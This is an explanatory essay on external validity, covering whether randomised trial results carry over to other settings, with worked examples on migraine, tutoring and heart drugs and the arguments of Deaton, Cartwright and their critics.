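# External validity: whether a trial result from one setting applies in another

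## What does a trial establish, and what does it leave open?

External validity is the degree to which an effect found in one study holds for other people, places, times, treatments or outcomes. The question comes up whenever somebody wants to act on a study done elsewhere. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, gives two examples: whether psychology experiments on college students generalise to the broader public, and whether a community development programme that worked in India would work in West Africa.

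Most of the debate concerns randomised controlled trials ("trials"), which assign people or groups to a treatment or a comparison condition by chance. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the method for farm plots in the 1920s, and medicine adopted it with Austin Bradford Hill's trial of the antibiotic streptomycin. It has since spread to education, social policy and development economics. *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2016) reports that by 2017 J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, was advertising 843 ongoing and completed randomised evaluations in 80 countries. Angus Deaton, an economist, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, accept that trials can identify causes, but dispute how useful a trial's result is beyond the people who took part. Researchers who study artificial intelligence face a similar problem, since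 developers keep replacing the systems under study.

### Random assignment and the average effect

In an invented example, six patients have migraine and could take a new drug. Each patient has two potential outcomes: the number of headache-free days next month without the drug, and the number with it. The difference between the two is the drug's effect on that patient.

| Patient | Days without the drug | Days with the drug | Effect |
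|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Ben | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Carla | 14 | 20 | +6 |
| Dev | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Eva | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Farid | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Mean | 15 | 17 | +2 |

The drug helps three of the six people, does nothing for Dev and harms the other two. The mean of the last column, 2 days, is the average treatment effect. Someone who saw only that figure might think the drug mildly benefits everyone.

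No investigator could fill in this table, because in a given month a patient either takes the drug or goes without it, and only one of the two outcomes happens. A trial can instead estimate the average treatment effect. If chance decides who gets the treatment, the mean outcome of the treated group minus the mean outcome of the comparison group is an unbiased estimate of that effect. This is true whatever else causes headaches, and whether or not anyone has measured those causes. In the published version of their paper, *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright call this theorem remarkable because it assumes so little.

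"Unbiased" means right on average over many imaginary repetitions, which is a weaker property than it sounds. There are 20 ways to put three of the six patients on the drug and leave three off it. Over all 20, the difference between the group means averages exactly 2 days, but a single draw can give anything from 0 to 4. Deaton and Cartwright split the difference that a trial observes into two parts:

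*difference between group means = average effect among the treated + imbalance in all other causes*

Suppose chance puts Ben, Carla and Eva on the drug. The difference between the groups is then 4 days. The drug's average effect on these three patients accounts for 3.3 of those days, and the other 0.7 arises because they would have had more good days than the others anyway. Larger samples tend to shrink such imbalances. Fisher saw that randomisation gives a sound basis for calculating how big the error is likely to be, though it does not remove the error. Popular accounts often leave this out. For example, a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank said that the estimate "constitutes the true impact of the program" because randomisation had eliminated every other factor. Deaton and Cartwright call the statement false because it confuses balance over many hypothetical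 trials with balance in the one trial that took place.

A trial's estimate can still be biased if the groups come to differ after assignment. Patients may guess which group they are in and behave differently, or staff may treat the groups differently. In a large trial of hormone therapy, side effects broke the blinding for nearly half of the women taking hormones but only a small percentage of those on placebo.

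A trial also reveals little about individual effects beyond their mean. Without further assumptions, it can't establish their median, their spread or the share of people harmed. In the migraine table, for example, if we sort the six outcomes with the drug from worst to best and do the same for the six without it, the drug column is at least as good at every rank. So even someone who knew both distributions exactly couldn't rule out that the drug harms nobody, although it harms a third of the people who take it.

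Suppose another clinic gives the drug to six patients, of whom one responds like Ana, one like Dev, two like Eva and two like Farid. The average effect there is −2 days. The mix of patients is different, but the drug is the same and nobody made a mistake in the first trial.

### Three claims that "it works" can make

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, complains that researchers say "it works" without specifying which of three things they mean: that a treatment worked there, in the study setting; that it works in general; or that it will work here, in the target setting where someone has to decide whether to use it. She finds all three claims combined in a sentence by the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, which mentions knowing "which programs work", credible impact evaluations, and reliable guidance to governments and donors beyond national borders.

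A well-run trial supports the claim that the treatment worked where it was tested. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, sets out the reasoning, which is close to a deduction. It assumes that a statistical dependence between two things calls for a causal explanation, and that everything apart from the treatment that affects the outcome has the same distribution in both groups. If the outcome is then more probable in the treated group, the treatment must have caused it in some members of that group. Cartwright says that such a method "clinches" its conclusion, whereas most scientific evidence only makes one more credible. Econometric models can also clinch causal conclusions, given the right assumptions, but the grounds for those assumptions must come from outside the study. In an ideal trial, random assignment, blinding and large samples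 provide support for the assumptions.

A trial can show that a treatment caused the outcome in some members of the group studied, which could be true even if the treatment harmed others. Cartwright argues that this is no better a basis for extrapolation than knowing that the treatment caused the outcome in any other individuals in any other circumstances. To conclude that the treatment works in general, one would need many trials on varied populations and a reason to expect the effect to carry over. One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, but the colour of one bird is only sometimes a guide to the colour of the next, and causal connections are often less dependable than that. Whether the treatment will work in a particular new setting also depends on support factors, the conditions that must be present alongside a treatment for it to act, and a trial run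 elsewhere does not show whether the new setting has them.

Many official schemes for grading evidence sort studies chiefly by design. Under the US Department of Education's standard, only a well-designed and well-implemented trial can count as "strong evidence of effectiveness", and no observational study can, as Deaton and Cartwright note. The economist Guido Imbens, whom they quote, places randomised experiments "at the very top" of the hierarchy of evidence. Such schemes do give some attention to the target setting. The Department of Education has advised schools to look for successful trials in two or more typical settings, including "school settings similar to yours", and a Scottish network that writes clinical guidelines reserves its A grade for evidence "directly applicable to the target population". Cartwright objects that these phrases are vague compared with the detailed rules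 for judging the trials themselves, so a school principal learns almost nothing about what makes a school similar. She sees the same weakness in the clearing houses that collect programmes that "work", which hold programmes with very good evidence of having worked somewhere or, with luck, "in a few somewheres".

The hierarchies are therefore easiest to defend as rankings of how well each method supports the claim "it worked there". Even for that claim, Deaton and Cartwright argue against a fixed order, because the best method depends on what investigators already know. William Gosset, the Guinness statistician who wrote as "Student", argued against Fisher that his own non-random layouts gave more precise estimates in field trials. Deaton and Cartwright think Gosset was right about precision. Fisher's method, randomization, prevailed because it gave a firmer basis for judging whether chance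 could explain a result.

### Internal and external validity, efficacy and effectiveness

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the usual terms, internal and external validity, in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) gave them their classic form in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables to which the effect can be generalised. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the *sine qua non*, because an experiment without it is uninterpretable, and said the question of external validity is "never completely answerable". They also warned that features which strengthen one often weaken the other. For instance, a test given before a course may sensitise pupils to the teaching,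 so that the result misrepresents pupils who never sat the test. Random assignment does not prevent this, because both groups sat the test.

Campbell later recalled that he had drawn the distinction partly because students in the 1950s thought randomisation took care of every threat to validity. In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four types, adding the validity of the statistics and of the general labels researchers give to what they studied. They confined external validity to persons, settings and times. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a standard textbook, widened it again, to whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and measurements. They also insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs. Strictly, then, nobody can call a trial "externally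 valid" without naming the inference they want to draw from it.

Deaton and Cartwright object that people tend to treat external validity as a yes-or-no test of whether the same result holds elsewhere. They argue that a trial can fail this test and still be useful, because researchers often learn what produced a result by working out why it did not repeat. They add that a successful repetition does little to show that the next attempt will succeed. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, later tried to make the concept more exact by distinguishing several versions of it, all of them relations between the effects that a mechanism produces in different settings. In a review of this literature, Findley, Kikuta and Denly observe that social scientists often invoke external validity as an ideal but rarely attempt a rigorous inference about it.

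In medicine, efficacy is what a treatment does in ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is what it does in practice. The word "ideal" can mislead because, as Cartwright points out, the circumstances of a trial are ideal only for showing that the treatment caused the outcome in some participants. Medical researchers have responded by separating explanatory trials, which investigate if and how an intervention can work, from pragmatic trials, which test it under the conditions of everyday care. A pragmatic trial is closer to ordinary practice, but it still establishes its result only for the clinics and patients that took part.

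### How settings differ

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish between differences in population, treatment, outcome and context. A longer list is more useful in practice. Most of the examples here come from Deaton and Cartwright.

- People: women and members of minorities have objected that drug trials on mostly healthy young white men may not apply to them.
- Place: a medical treatment that works in a cold climate may not work in the tropics.
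- Time: a result from a period of low inflation may not hold when inflation is high. Nobody can verify an inference about the future when the study is done, as Findley and colleagues note.
- Treatment version: two therapists may both offer "cognitive therapy" and do different things in the room, and it is hard to say exactly what such a therapy consists of.
- Implementer: the economist Jean Drèze says of foreign agencies running trials in India that "there tends to be a lot going on other than the treatment".
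- Scale: what happens when a few people receive a programme may change when everyone does.
- Outcome: the choice of measure can reverse the sign of an effect. If one person's income falls from 100 to 50 and another's rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the average change is a gain in money and a loss in logarithms, which track proportions.

### What a trial can do without travelling

Some uses of a trial don't depend on whether its result applies elsewhere, and Deaton and Cartwright think that preoccupation with external validity has led people to undervalue these uses. One is refuting a universal claim, which takes only a single sound counterexample from any setting. Many economists doubted that poverty traps exist, or that aid could help people escape them. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues then tested a package of livestock, training and support for very poor households in six countries, and found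 largely positive and persistent effects in all but Honduras, where the chickens given to households died. These results make it hard to maintain that no such package can help, whatever the programme would do in a seventh country.

The same trials serve as proof of concept by showing that the treatment can work somewhere. This matters most early on. The trial methodologist Curtis Meinert remarked that it is pointless to ask whether a treatment works differently in men and women until somebody has shown that it works in someone.

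A trial can also show donors whether a project they paid for achieved its aims among the people it served. If the World Bank runs an evaluation for this reason, it has met its duty to its funders, but other governments need a further argument that the result applies in their own settings before they can use it.

The remaining use of a trial is to estimate the average effect in a whole population from which the investigators drew their participants at random. The average effect in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the average in the population. Such trials are uncommon, since most recruit volunteers or whoever is at hand. Random sampling also does not make the estimate precise. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a population in which the average effect is zero but a few people gain a great deal, as might happen with small business loans. Standard tests should give false positives in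 about 5 per cent of trials, but they did so in 14 per cent with 25 people in each group and 6 per cent with 500. This was partly because the tests behaved erratically when a sample contained one of the rare large gainers, and partly because the sample's average effect differed from the population's. Another problem arises if people affect one another's outcomes, as they do with an infectious disease. If only a small random sample is vaccinated, most of the infection around them still circulates, so the average effect in that sample may differ from the effect of vaccinating everybody.

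## Why does “it worked there” not show that it will work here?

None of those uses helps an official who reads about a successful trial in another country and has to decide whether to copy the programme at home. The official needs an argument that starts from the trial and ends with a prediction about a different place. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, writes out the weakest such argument that she thinks is still valid. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

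1. The programme can play a causal role in producing the outcome there.
2. If it can play that role there, it can also play it here.
3. At least some people here have the support factors that the programme needs to do any good.

Conclusion: the programme will do some good for some people here.

Cartwright uses "causal principle" to mean the full set of causes that affect an outcome in a given setting, how much each one contributes and how the contributions combine. A programme's causal role is its place in that principle.

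A trial supports only the claim about what happened there. Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, argues that anyone who concludes that the programme will work here needs evidence for the other two claims as well. Such evidence is harder to find. Clearing houses collect programmes that have worked somewhere, but nobody keeps a comparable collection of facts about causal roles and support factors. Cartwright thinks it takes a lot of theory to show that a programme has the same causal role in two places. Identifying the support factors also takes theory, and finding out who has them takes local knowledge.

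The three premises support only the modest conclusion that the programme will help some people. It could still harm everyone else, so an official might accept all three premises and be right to reject it. To predict that the average outcome will improve, the official must also know whether the gains outweigh the losses. Cartwright concentrates on the modest conclusion because bolder predictions need the same information and more.

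The conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain premise. Suppose the official is 95 per cent sure of the trial and 70 per cent sure of each of the other two premises, and that the three doubts are independent. The chance that all three premises hold is then about 47 per cent. A larger and better trial that made the official 99 per cent sure of its result would raise that chance only to 49 per cent, whereas local enquiries that raised confidence in one of the other premises from 70 to 80 per cent would raise it to 53 per cent. These invented figures illustrate why Cartwright objects to putting most of the effort into the quality of the trial.

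### Support factors and the house fire

Cartwright's account of support factors comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who in 1965 described causes as INUS conditions, meaning *insufficient* but *necessary* parts of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate the idea with a house that burns down because somebody left the television on. Leaving the television on is insufficient, because it starts a fire only if there is also, say, a wiring fault and something nearby that catches fire easily. It is a necessary part of this set of causes, because the other two would not have started the fire without it. The whole set is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because lightning or a dropped cigarette can also burn a house down. Epidemiologists call such a set of causes a "causal pie".

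Suppose an experimenter switches on the televisions in a random half of the houses in a town with old wiring. More of those houses burn, and the experimenter correctly concludes that televisions cause fires there. A colleague repeats the experiment in a town with new wiring and correctly finds no difference.

Social programmes have support factors of the same kind. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve the children's health if there is no working clinic. Cartwright reports that Santiago Levy, the founder of Mexico's cash-transfer programme Progresa, has said the programme will obviously fail in many of the places that want to copy it, some of which have no clinics.

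A support factor differs from other things that improve the outcome. A good breakfast may raise a child's test score whether or not the school runs a tutoring programme, and if it adds the same amount either way, it is simply another cause of high scores. It counts as a support factor only if the tutoring does more for children who have eaten. Deaton and Cartwright keep the two apart in an equation:

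*Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ)Tᵢ + γ₁xᵢ₁ + γ₂xᵢ₂ + …*

Here *Yᵢ* is the outcome for person *i*, and *Tᵢ* is 1 if that person gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. The *x*'s are the other causes of the outcome, and each *γ* is the amount that one of them adds. The list *wᵢ* contains the person's support factors, and *θ(wᵢ)* is the treatment's effect on that person. The average treatment effect is therefore the average of *θ(wᵢ)* over everyone in the population. Two populations with the same equation have the same average effect if and only if *θ(wᵢ)* has the same average in both.

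A trial estimates that average without requiring the investigators to know what *θ* looks like or to identify any of the support factors. This makes the trial easier to run, but the investigators may finish it knowing the average and not what it depends on.

### How a good result becomes a bad one

Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 10 points for pupils who attend school regularly and have a tutor who speaks their language, and has no effect on other pupils. In the district that ran the trial, 60 per cent of pupils have both support factors, but in the district that wants to copy the programme, only 10 per cent do. The average effect is therefore 6 points in the first district and 1 point in the second.

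Suppose instead that tutoring takes pupils out of ordinary lessons, so that those without both factors lose 5 points. The average effect is still well above zero in the study setting but negative in the target setting.

| Setting | Pupils with both factors | Average effect if the rest gain nothing | Average effect if the rest lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 60% | +6 | +4 |
| Target | 10% | +1 | −3.5 |

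Only the mix of people has changed, as with the second migraine clinic. A trial with a million pupils would have found the same 4-point effect. The average effect changes sign when fewer than a third of pupils have both factors.

If exactly one third of the district's pupils gain 10 points and the rest lose 5, the average effect is zero. A trial there would find no average effect, and people might then drop a programme that would help a third of the pupils. In Cartwright's terms, a positive average shows that a treatment can play a positive causal role under the local principle, but the treatment may also play that role where the average is zero.

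Knowing how common each factor is on its own is not enough either. In a third district, 70 per cent of pupils might attend regularly and 70 per cent might have a suitable tutor. The share with both could be from 40 to 70 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Even if the programme harms nobody, its average effect there could be from 4 to 7 points. Deaton and Cartwright therefore say that users of a trial often need to know the joint distribution of the causes, which usually has to come from observational data.

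### When the causal role is local

In the tutoring example, the two districts shared an equation and differed only in their pupils. In other cases the equation itself differs between settings. Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie describe a machine, in the style of the cartoonist Rube Goldberg, in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A trial on this machine would correctly show that effect, but the result would be useless to someone who had a kite and a pencil without the machine.

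The kite machine is an extreme example of the structures people build to create some causal connections and block others. Deaton and Cartwright mention cars designed so that they cannot be started in reverse. They also point out that pressing a lever makes toast in a toaster but not in a car, although the principle of the lever is the same in both. Social arrangements can have similar effects. For example, a programme that motivates people with the prospect of promotion will achieve nothing under a political system that fixes their place in society.

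Things made for the same purpose may work differently inside. Cartwright found three toasters on sale, priced from about £41 to £158, and doubted that they had the same mechanism. She accepts that two human populations may be more alike than two toasters, but says that anyone who relies on that similarity should have evidence for it.

Cartwright and Hardie separate a missing support factor from a missing causal role because the remedies differ. A government can sometimes supply a missing support factor, but if the programme has no causal role in the new setting, supplying more of what supported it elsewhere is a waste. Their example is a nutrition project in Bangladesh that taught mothers about diet. A shortage of food would have been a missing support factor, but in households where the mother-in-law hands out the food, teaching the mother had no causal role to support. The distinction is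 not sharp, since one could also call "the mother controls the food" a support factor. If the list *wᵢ* is long enough, many differences in causal role become differences in support factors. The distinction still helps in deciding what to look for, but the argument does not depend on exactly where it is drawn.

A policy can also change the causal principle it relies on. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the observed relation between inflation and unemployment would break down once politicians tried to reduce unemployment by manipulating inflation. To predict whether a policy will work here, we therefore need to know which principle will hold here after the policy is in place. John Stuart Mill had already concluded that economics could not be an inductive science, because the underlying causes shift too often for past regularities to be a safe guide.

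### True principles that are too general to use

Deaton and Cartwright accept that some general principles hold everywhere, such as "people respond to incentives", even if more specific ones are local. But a principle usually becomes more general by becoming more abstract. In Cartwright's example from geometry, a body that moves freely over any surface takes the shortest path, which follows a great circle on a sphere and a straight line on a flat plane. Someone who knows only the general principle can't plot the course without finding out the shape of the surface.

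It can be just as hard to tell which abstract description fits a policy. Cartwright discusses social workers' worry about British child welfare policy, which puts heavy pressure on parents to attend parenting classes. It may be true everywhere that well-informed carers are better for children, and also that public humiliation can make people aggressive. Making a father attend a class informs him, but in some communities it may also humiliate him, and he may take this out on the child. So the same policy could help children in one community and endanger them in another, even though both principles hold in each. To predict the outcome, a social worker has to know what attending a class means to the fathers there.

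### Why repeating the trial is not enough

An obvious response is to repeat the trial elsewhere. If the programme works in two places, or ten, it seems reasonable to expect it to work in the next.

Bertrand Russell described a chicken that reasons this way. A farmer feeds her every morning, and she comes to expect food whenever he appears. On Christmas morning he wrings her neck. Deaton and Cartwright point out that a randomised trial would not have helped, because it would have confirmed that the farmer's arrival led to food. The chicken was right about the causal relation she had observed, but she did not understand the economic arrangement that produced it.

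The tutoring example shows how this can happen with trials. Ten trials in ten districts where about 60 per cent of pupils have both support factors will each find a gain of about 4 points, but they won't show that the gain would be smaller in a district where 10 per cent have them. A single trial in a district with poor attendance would be more informative than the last nine of the ten. The trials need to cover conditions like those in the target setting, and investigators can't be sure they do until they have some idea which conditions matter.

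Cartwright agrees that more trials, especially in varied circumstances, strengthen the case for a shared causal role, and objects only to relying on their number alone. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of the economists Michael Kremer and Alaka Holla, who wrote, based on a Kenyan trial, that free school uniforms reduce teenage pregnancy and dropout by 10 to 15 per cent, but did not say where. Duflo and Kremer were more careful about another programme, recommending its expansion "at least in India" because evaluators had tested it in two contexts there and it had already run on a large scale. Deaton and Cartwright still regard this as induction by counting cases. That seems a little harsh, since having run a programme at scale in a country bears directly on whether it can work there.

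The other obvious response is to run a trial here. Cartwright accepts this would be good evidence, but says nobody ever really does it, because the trial happens earlier and usually on a sample that does not represent the whole population. Her point is correct, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the causes change. If a city tests a programme in a fair sample of its schools this year and extends it to the rest next year, conditions will differ little from those in the trial unless extending the programme changes the schools. If the city waits ten years, conditions may differ as much as they do between two countries.

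### Against "similarity" and "external validity"

The usual advice is to apply a trial's result where the new population is similar enough to the one in the trial. Cartwright and Hardie reject this in their book *Evidence-Based Policy*. A reviewer for a World Bank blog lists four of their objections:

- The idea of "the same treatment" is too vague, since teaching mothers may be the right programme in one place and teaching mothers-in-law in another.
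- The same average effect is an "absurdly tough" thing to expect, because it depends on the whole mix of people and circumstances.
- Similarity is the wrong idea, because without an account of the support factors nobody can say which similarities matter.
- Looking for similarity is wasteful, because the mix of people in a trial is rarely the best one to aim for.

Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment that followed families who moved from poor neighbourhoods to better ones, illustrates the problem of choosing which similarities matter. The economist Jens Ludwig and his colleagues cautioned that its results strictly applied only to people who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving and were organised enough to apply. Cartwright asks why they listed these features and not others, such as where the cities were. A defensible list would name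 the support factors, or at least features that reliably go with them.

The objection about waste is perhaps the most useful in practice. In the version of the tutoring example where some pupils lose 5 points, the target district is very different from the study district, and offering the programme to everyone there would do harm. But if the district offered it only to the 10 per cent of pupils who have both support factors, each would gain 10 points, compared with an average of 4 in the trial.

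Cartwright shows in *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’* that the average effect will be the same size in two places if the same causal laws hold in both and each kind of case is equally common in both. Otherwise, the averages would match only by coincidence. The effect will at least have the same direction if the same causal laws hold and the treatment acts in the same direction on every kind of case, however common each kind is. If the tutoring never harms anyone, for example, no mix of pupils can make its average effect negative. It is therefore worth checking whether a programme harms anyone before moving it, even if it does well on average.

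Cartwright concludes that external validity is "the wrong idea". This criticism is fair if external validity means that the same average effect, or an effect in the same direction, must appear again, but it applies less well to the broader definition that Shadish, Cook and Campbell give. A researcher could accept her whole argument as an account of what external validity requires.

### Capacities

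Cartwright suggests looking for something other than the average effect that might stay constant from place to place. A cause has what she calls a capacity, and Mill called a tendency, if it makes a stable contribution to the outcome across a range of situations. When a magnet lifts a pin, the earth still pulls the pin down as strongly as before, but the pin's motion depends on everything acting on it. Cartwright suggests that smaller classes may likewise still have helped pupils in California, even though a hurried state-wide reduction in class sizes lowered the quality of teaching and produced little overall improvement.

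If a treatment has a stable capacity, we can predict the direction of the difference it will make without knowing how the other causes are distributed. This prediction compares the outcome with what it would have been if everything else about the new policy had happened without the treatment. Scores may still fall overall if introducing the treatment brings other changes that lower them, such as the hiring of less able teachers in California.

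Capacities are hard to establish, as Cartwright stresses. She calls a result from one trial at best "a single rock" in the foundation that a claim about a capacity needs. We know that gravity is still acting on the rising pin only because we can calculate the magnet's pull and subtract it, and social scientists seldom have a theory that lets them do the same. Many causes may not make separate contributions. Mill thought that the method suited physics and political economy but not chemistry, where the whole is not the sum of its parts. The philosopher Julian Reiss doubts that stable tendencies are very common even in political economy.

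Cartwright's account has a further difficulty. She and Hardie say that a stable tendency generally belongs to a team of causes, not to one of them alone. The sun's pull on a planet, for instance, also depends on the planet's mass and distance. If the tutoring programme has a stable tendency only together with regular attendance and a suitable tutor, we still have to find out who has the other two. Capacities show how a result from one place could bear on another where almost everything else is different, but we still need the claim about support factors.

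### What defenders of trials reply

One defence of trials is that they produce more credible estimates than the alternatives. In 2010 Deaton argued that trials had no special claim to produce credible and useful knowledge, and Guido Imbens challenged him the same year. Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge had already praised the statistical approach behind trials because it needs little theory and lets effects differ almost without limit from one person to another. If they are right, this is a good answer to anyone who, like Deaton and Cartwright, ranks trials no higher than other studies. Deaton and Cartwright reply that "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". More credible estimates strengthen only the premise that the programme worked there.

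Many defenders also say they never thought otherwise. Banerjee and Duflo, two leading advocates of trials in development economics, recognised in a 2009 review that a programme may work differently on a large scale. Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that many advocates want to know what works under which circumstances, and that some trials are designed to find this out. The American negative income tax experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, gave different groups different combinations of a guaranteed income and a tax rate on earnings, so analysts could estimate how people's work changed with the terms of the scheme, including terms that no group had received. This example refutes the claim that trials can teach us nothing about when a treatment works, but not Cartwright's argument, because researchers who design trials this way are gathering the evidence she says is missing.

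The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke address this argument directly, suggesting that most people who analyse data for a living believe "heterogeneity is limited enough" for the past to inform the future. If support factors are nearly universal, or vary little between places, the premises about the target setting are usually true and an official can often take them for granted. Whether support factors are this uniform is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drugs and school programmes. Deaton and Cartwright say that trials in economics and social policy generally find different average effects in different places, even in the unusual cases where all the effects point the same way.

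Angrist and Pischke also argue that small studies can measure quantities that apply widely. They cite studies of baseball stadium vendors and Zurich bicycle messengers, which economists used to estimate how much more people work when their pay rises temporarily. Cartwright agrees that this can happen. Galileo could learn about gravity from balls rolling down slopes, and Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs a century later. But a study of vendors can't show that there is one such quantity for all workers, or that a vendor's decision to work at a popular game reflects it. Both claims have to come from economic theory, and Cartwright doubts that theories of labour supply are as secure as the theory of gravity.

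Another objection is that observational studies have the same problem. Deaton and Cartwright agree, and extend the point to laboratory experiments. Cartwright's own statement of the argument covers cohort and case-control studies as well as trials. The objection therefore applies only to the view that trial results are harder to apply elsewhere than other evidence. Deaton and Cartwright come close to this view in places. They note that a trial needs cooperative local authorities, compliant participants and a community that will accept random allocation, so trials may take place in unusual settings, while observational data are often more widely available. Cartwright, in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, adds that a trial is most attractive when investigators don't know the other causes of an outcome, which is also when they are least able to say whether those causes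 are present elsewhere. These are reasonable warnings about how people use trials, but they don't show that trial results must be harder to apply elsewhere, since investigators can choose typical sites and measure likely support factors during the trial.

Cartwright distinguishes this problem from David Hume's problem of induction, though some critics may feel they are the same. Hume asked how past experience can justify any belief about the future. Cartwright's problem presupposes an answer to that question, because she assumes that nature has general principles and that people can discover them. Knowing some of these principles helps people foresee when a policy will fail. She calls her difficulty "Mill's problem of induction". The distinction is convincing because Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction and so gives no reason to trust one trial more than another, while the absence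 of clinics is a specific reason to expect a health programme to fail in one country and not in its neighbour.

The hardest reply to answer is that nobody ever fully knows the support factors. If an official must have evidence for every premise, and then evidence that this evidence is relevant, the demands never end and no trial could ever justify a policy anywhere else. Cartwright admits the regress and calls it "the human condition". She says that people have to stop somewhere reasonable and defensible. For example, a glance at the monitor is generally enough to show that a security camera is working, even though thieves in films fake the picture. She and Hardie also tell readers not to despair if their argument has gaps, because a policy may still be worth trying when its success is uncertain. They recommend imagining that the policy has already failed and asking what went wrong, which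 can reveal support factors. The World Bank reviewer liked this advice but complained that the book does not discuss experiments on mechanisms or the study of how effects vary, which could help find those factors.

This answer does not require the argument to meet an impossible standard, but Cartwright sometimes writes as though the standard were stricter. She and Hardie say that an argument with gaps provides no support unless we suppose that the gaps can be filled. Yet a trial can raise the chance of success elsewhere even when nobody has identified any support factors. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new programmes work in the first place that tests them. Of those 20, 10 also work in a second place, and none of the other 80 do. A programme then has a 10 per cent chance of working in the second place before the first trial, and a 50 per cent chance after a positive result.

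An official who knew these figures would have good reason to take the trial seriously, even without a theory of why the programme worked. But the calculation depends on the figure of one half, which replaces Cartwright's two premises about the target setting. That figure is a claim about how often results carry over, and the official would have to get it from the record of programmes tried in more than one place.

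## When can a doctor assume that a trial result applies to a patient?

Doctors decide every day whether a trial result applies to a patient, usually without a record of how often results carry over. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that asks doctors to base treatment on published research, especially trials, gives them a default rule. *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (Guyatt, Sackett and Cook, 1994) said there is little question that a trial's result applies to a patient who could have joined the trial. For any other patient, the doctor should ask whether there is "some compelling reason why the results should not be applied". Guyatt, Sackett and Cook expected doctors to find such a reason only rarely. The result would probably still apply to a patient who was two years too old for the trial, or more severely ill than the participants.

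Deaton and Cartwright criticise this rule because they put the burden of proof on anyone who extends a trial's estimate beyond its participants, even to other people in the population they came from. The two sides therefore disagree about what a doctor should do when she knows of no important difference between her patient and the trial's participants, but can't show that there is none.

### The usual calculation

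Doctors who follow the rule usually carry over a relative effect. If 20 per cent of the comparison group die and 15 per cent of the treated group do, the treatment has lowered the risk of death by 5 percentage points, which is a relative risk reduction of 25 per cent. The doctor then estimates the patient's own risk without treatment, called the baseline risk, and multiplies:

*absolute benefit = baseline risk × relative risk reduction*

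Fuller and Flores (2015), in *The Risk GP Model*, call this way of reasoning the standard model of prediction in medicine. "GP" stands for generalisation and particularisation, because the doctor generalises the trial result to a wider population and then applies it to a particular patient.

Guyatt and colleagues work through the calculation for two men who have just had heart attacks. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, cut the risk of death after a heart attack by about 25 per cent. The first man is 40, had a small heart attack and is willing to stop smoking, so his risk of dying within a year may be as low as 1 per cent. The second is older, has an irregular heartbeat and still smokes, and his risk may be 10 per cent. Guyatt and colleagues also suppose that the drug causes serious fatigue in 10 per cent of people who take it. The last row of the table adds an invented harm, a fatal reaction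 in 5 of every 1,000 patients, whatever their baseline risk.

| | Low-risk man | High-risk man |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in a year without the drug | 1% | 10% |
| Risk with the drug | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Patients treated to prevent one death | 400 | 40 |
| Patients with fatigue per death prevented | 40 | 4 |
| Net lives saved per 1,000 treated, with the invented fatal reaction | −2.5 | +20 |

With the fatal reaction included, the drug is a good choice for the high-risk man and a bad one for the low-risk man. Benefit and harm are equal at a baseline risk of 2 per cent, which is the risk of the harm (0.5 per cent) divided by the relative risk reduction (0.25). Treatment is worthwhile only above that baseline risk. If the harm is less serious than death, the doctor and patient must also decide how many cases of it would be as bad as one death.

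Fatigue matters less than it appears to in the table, because a doctor can take tired patients off the drug and keep treating the others. Guyatt and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for sudden, severe harms such as bleeding. In a trial of the blood thinner warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the drug cut strokes from 4.3 to 0.9 per cent a year, so about 30 people had to take it for a year to prevent one stroke. If 1 per cent of patients have a major bleed each year, warfarin causes about one such bleed for every three strokes it prevents.

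### Does the relative effect stay the same?

The calculation assumes that the drug cuts the risk by the same proportion in both men, but this need not be true. Suppose that of every 100 patients in a trial, 15 would die with or without the drug and 5 would die only without it. The drug then cuts deaths from 20 to 15, or by 25 per cent. In another clinic, 18 of every 100 patients would die either way and 2 would die only without the drug. Their baseline risk is also 20 per cent, but the drug cuts deaths from 20 to 18, or by only 10 per cent.

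The effect also can't be constant across patients for every way of describing the outcome. If beta-blockers cut the risk of dying by a quarter in both heart attack patients, they raise the chance of surviving by about 0.3 per cent in the low-risk man and 2.8 per cent in the high-risk man. Assuming a constant relative effect on survival therefore gives different predictions from assuming a constant relative effect on death.

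Evidence is needed to tell whether relative effects are stable in practice. Guyatt and colleagues report that the effect of beta-blockers was consistent across patients with higher and lower baseline risks, which supports using the calculation for those drugs. But David Sackett, one of the three authors, was more cautious about relative effects in general. In a 1997 textbook, he and other colleagues called the stability of these effects "a big assumption".

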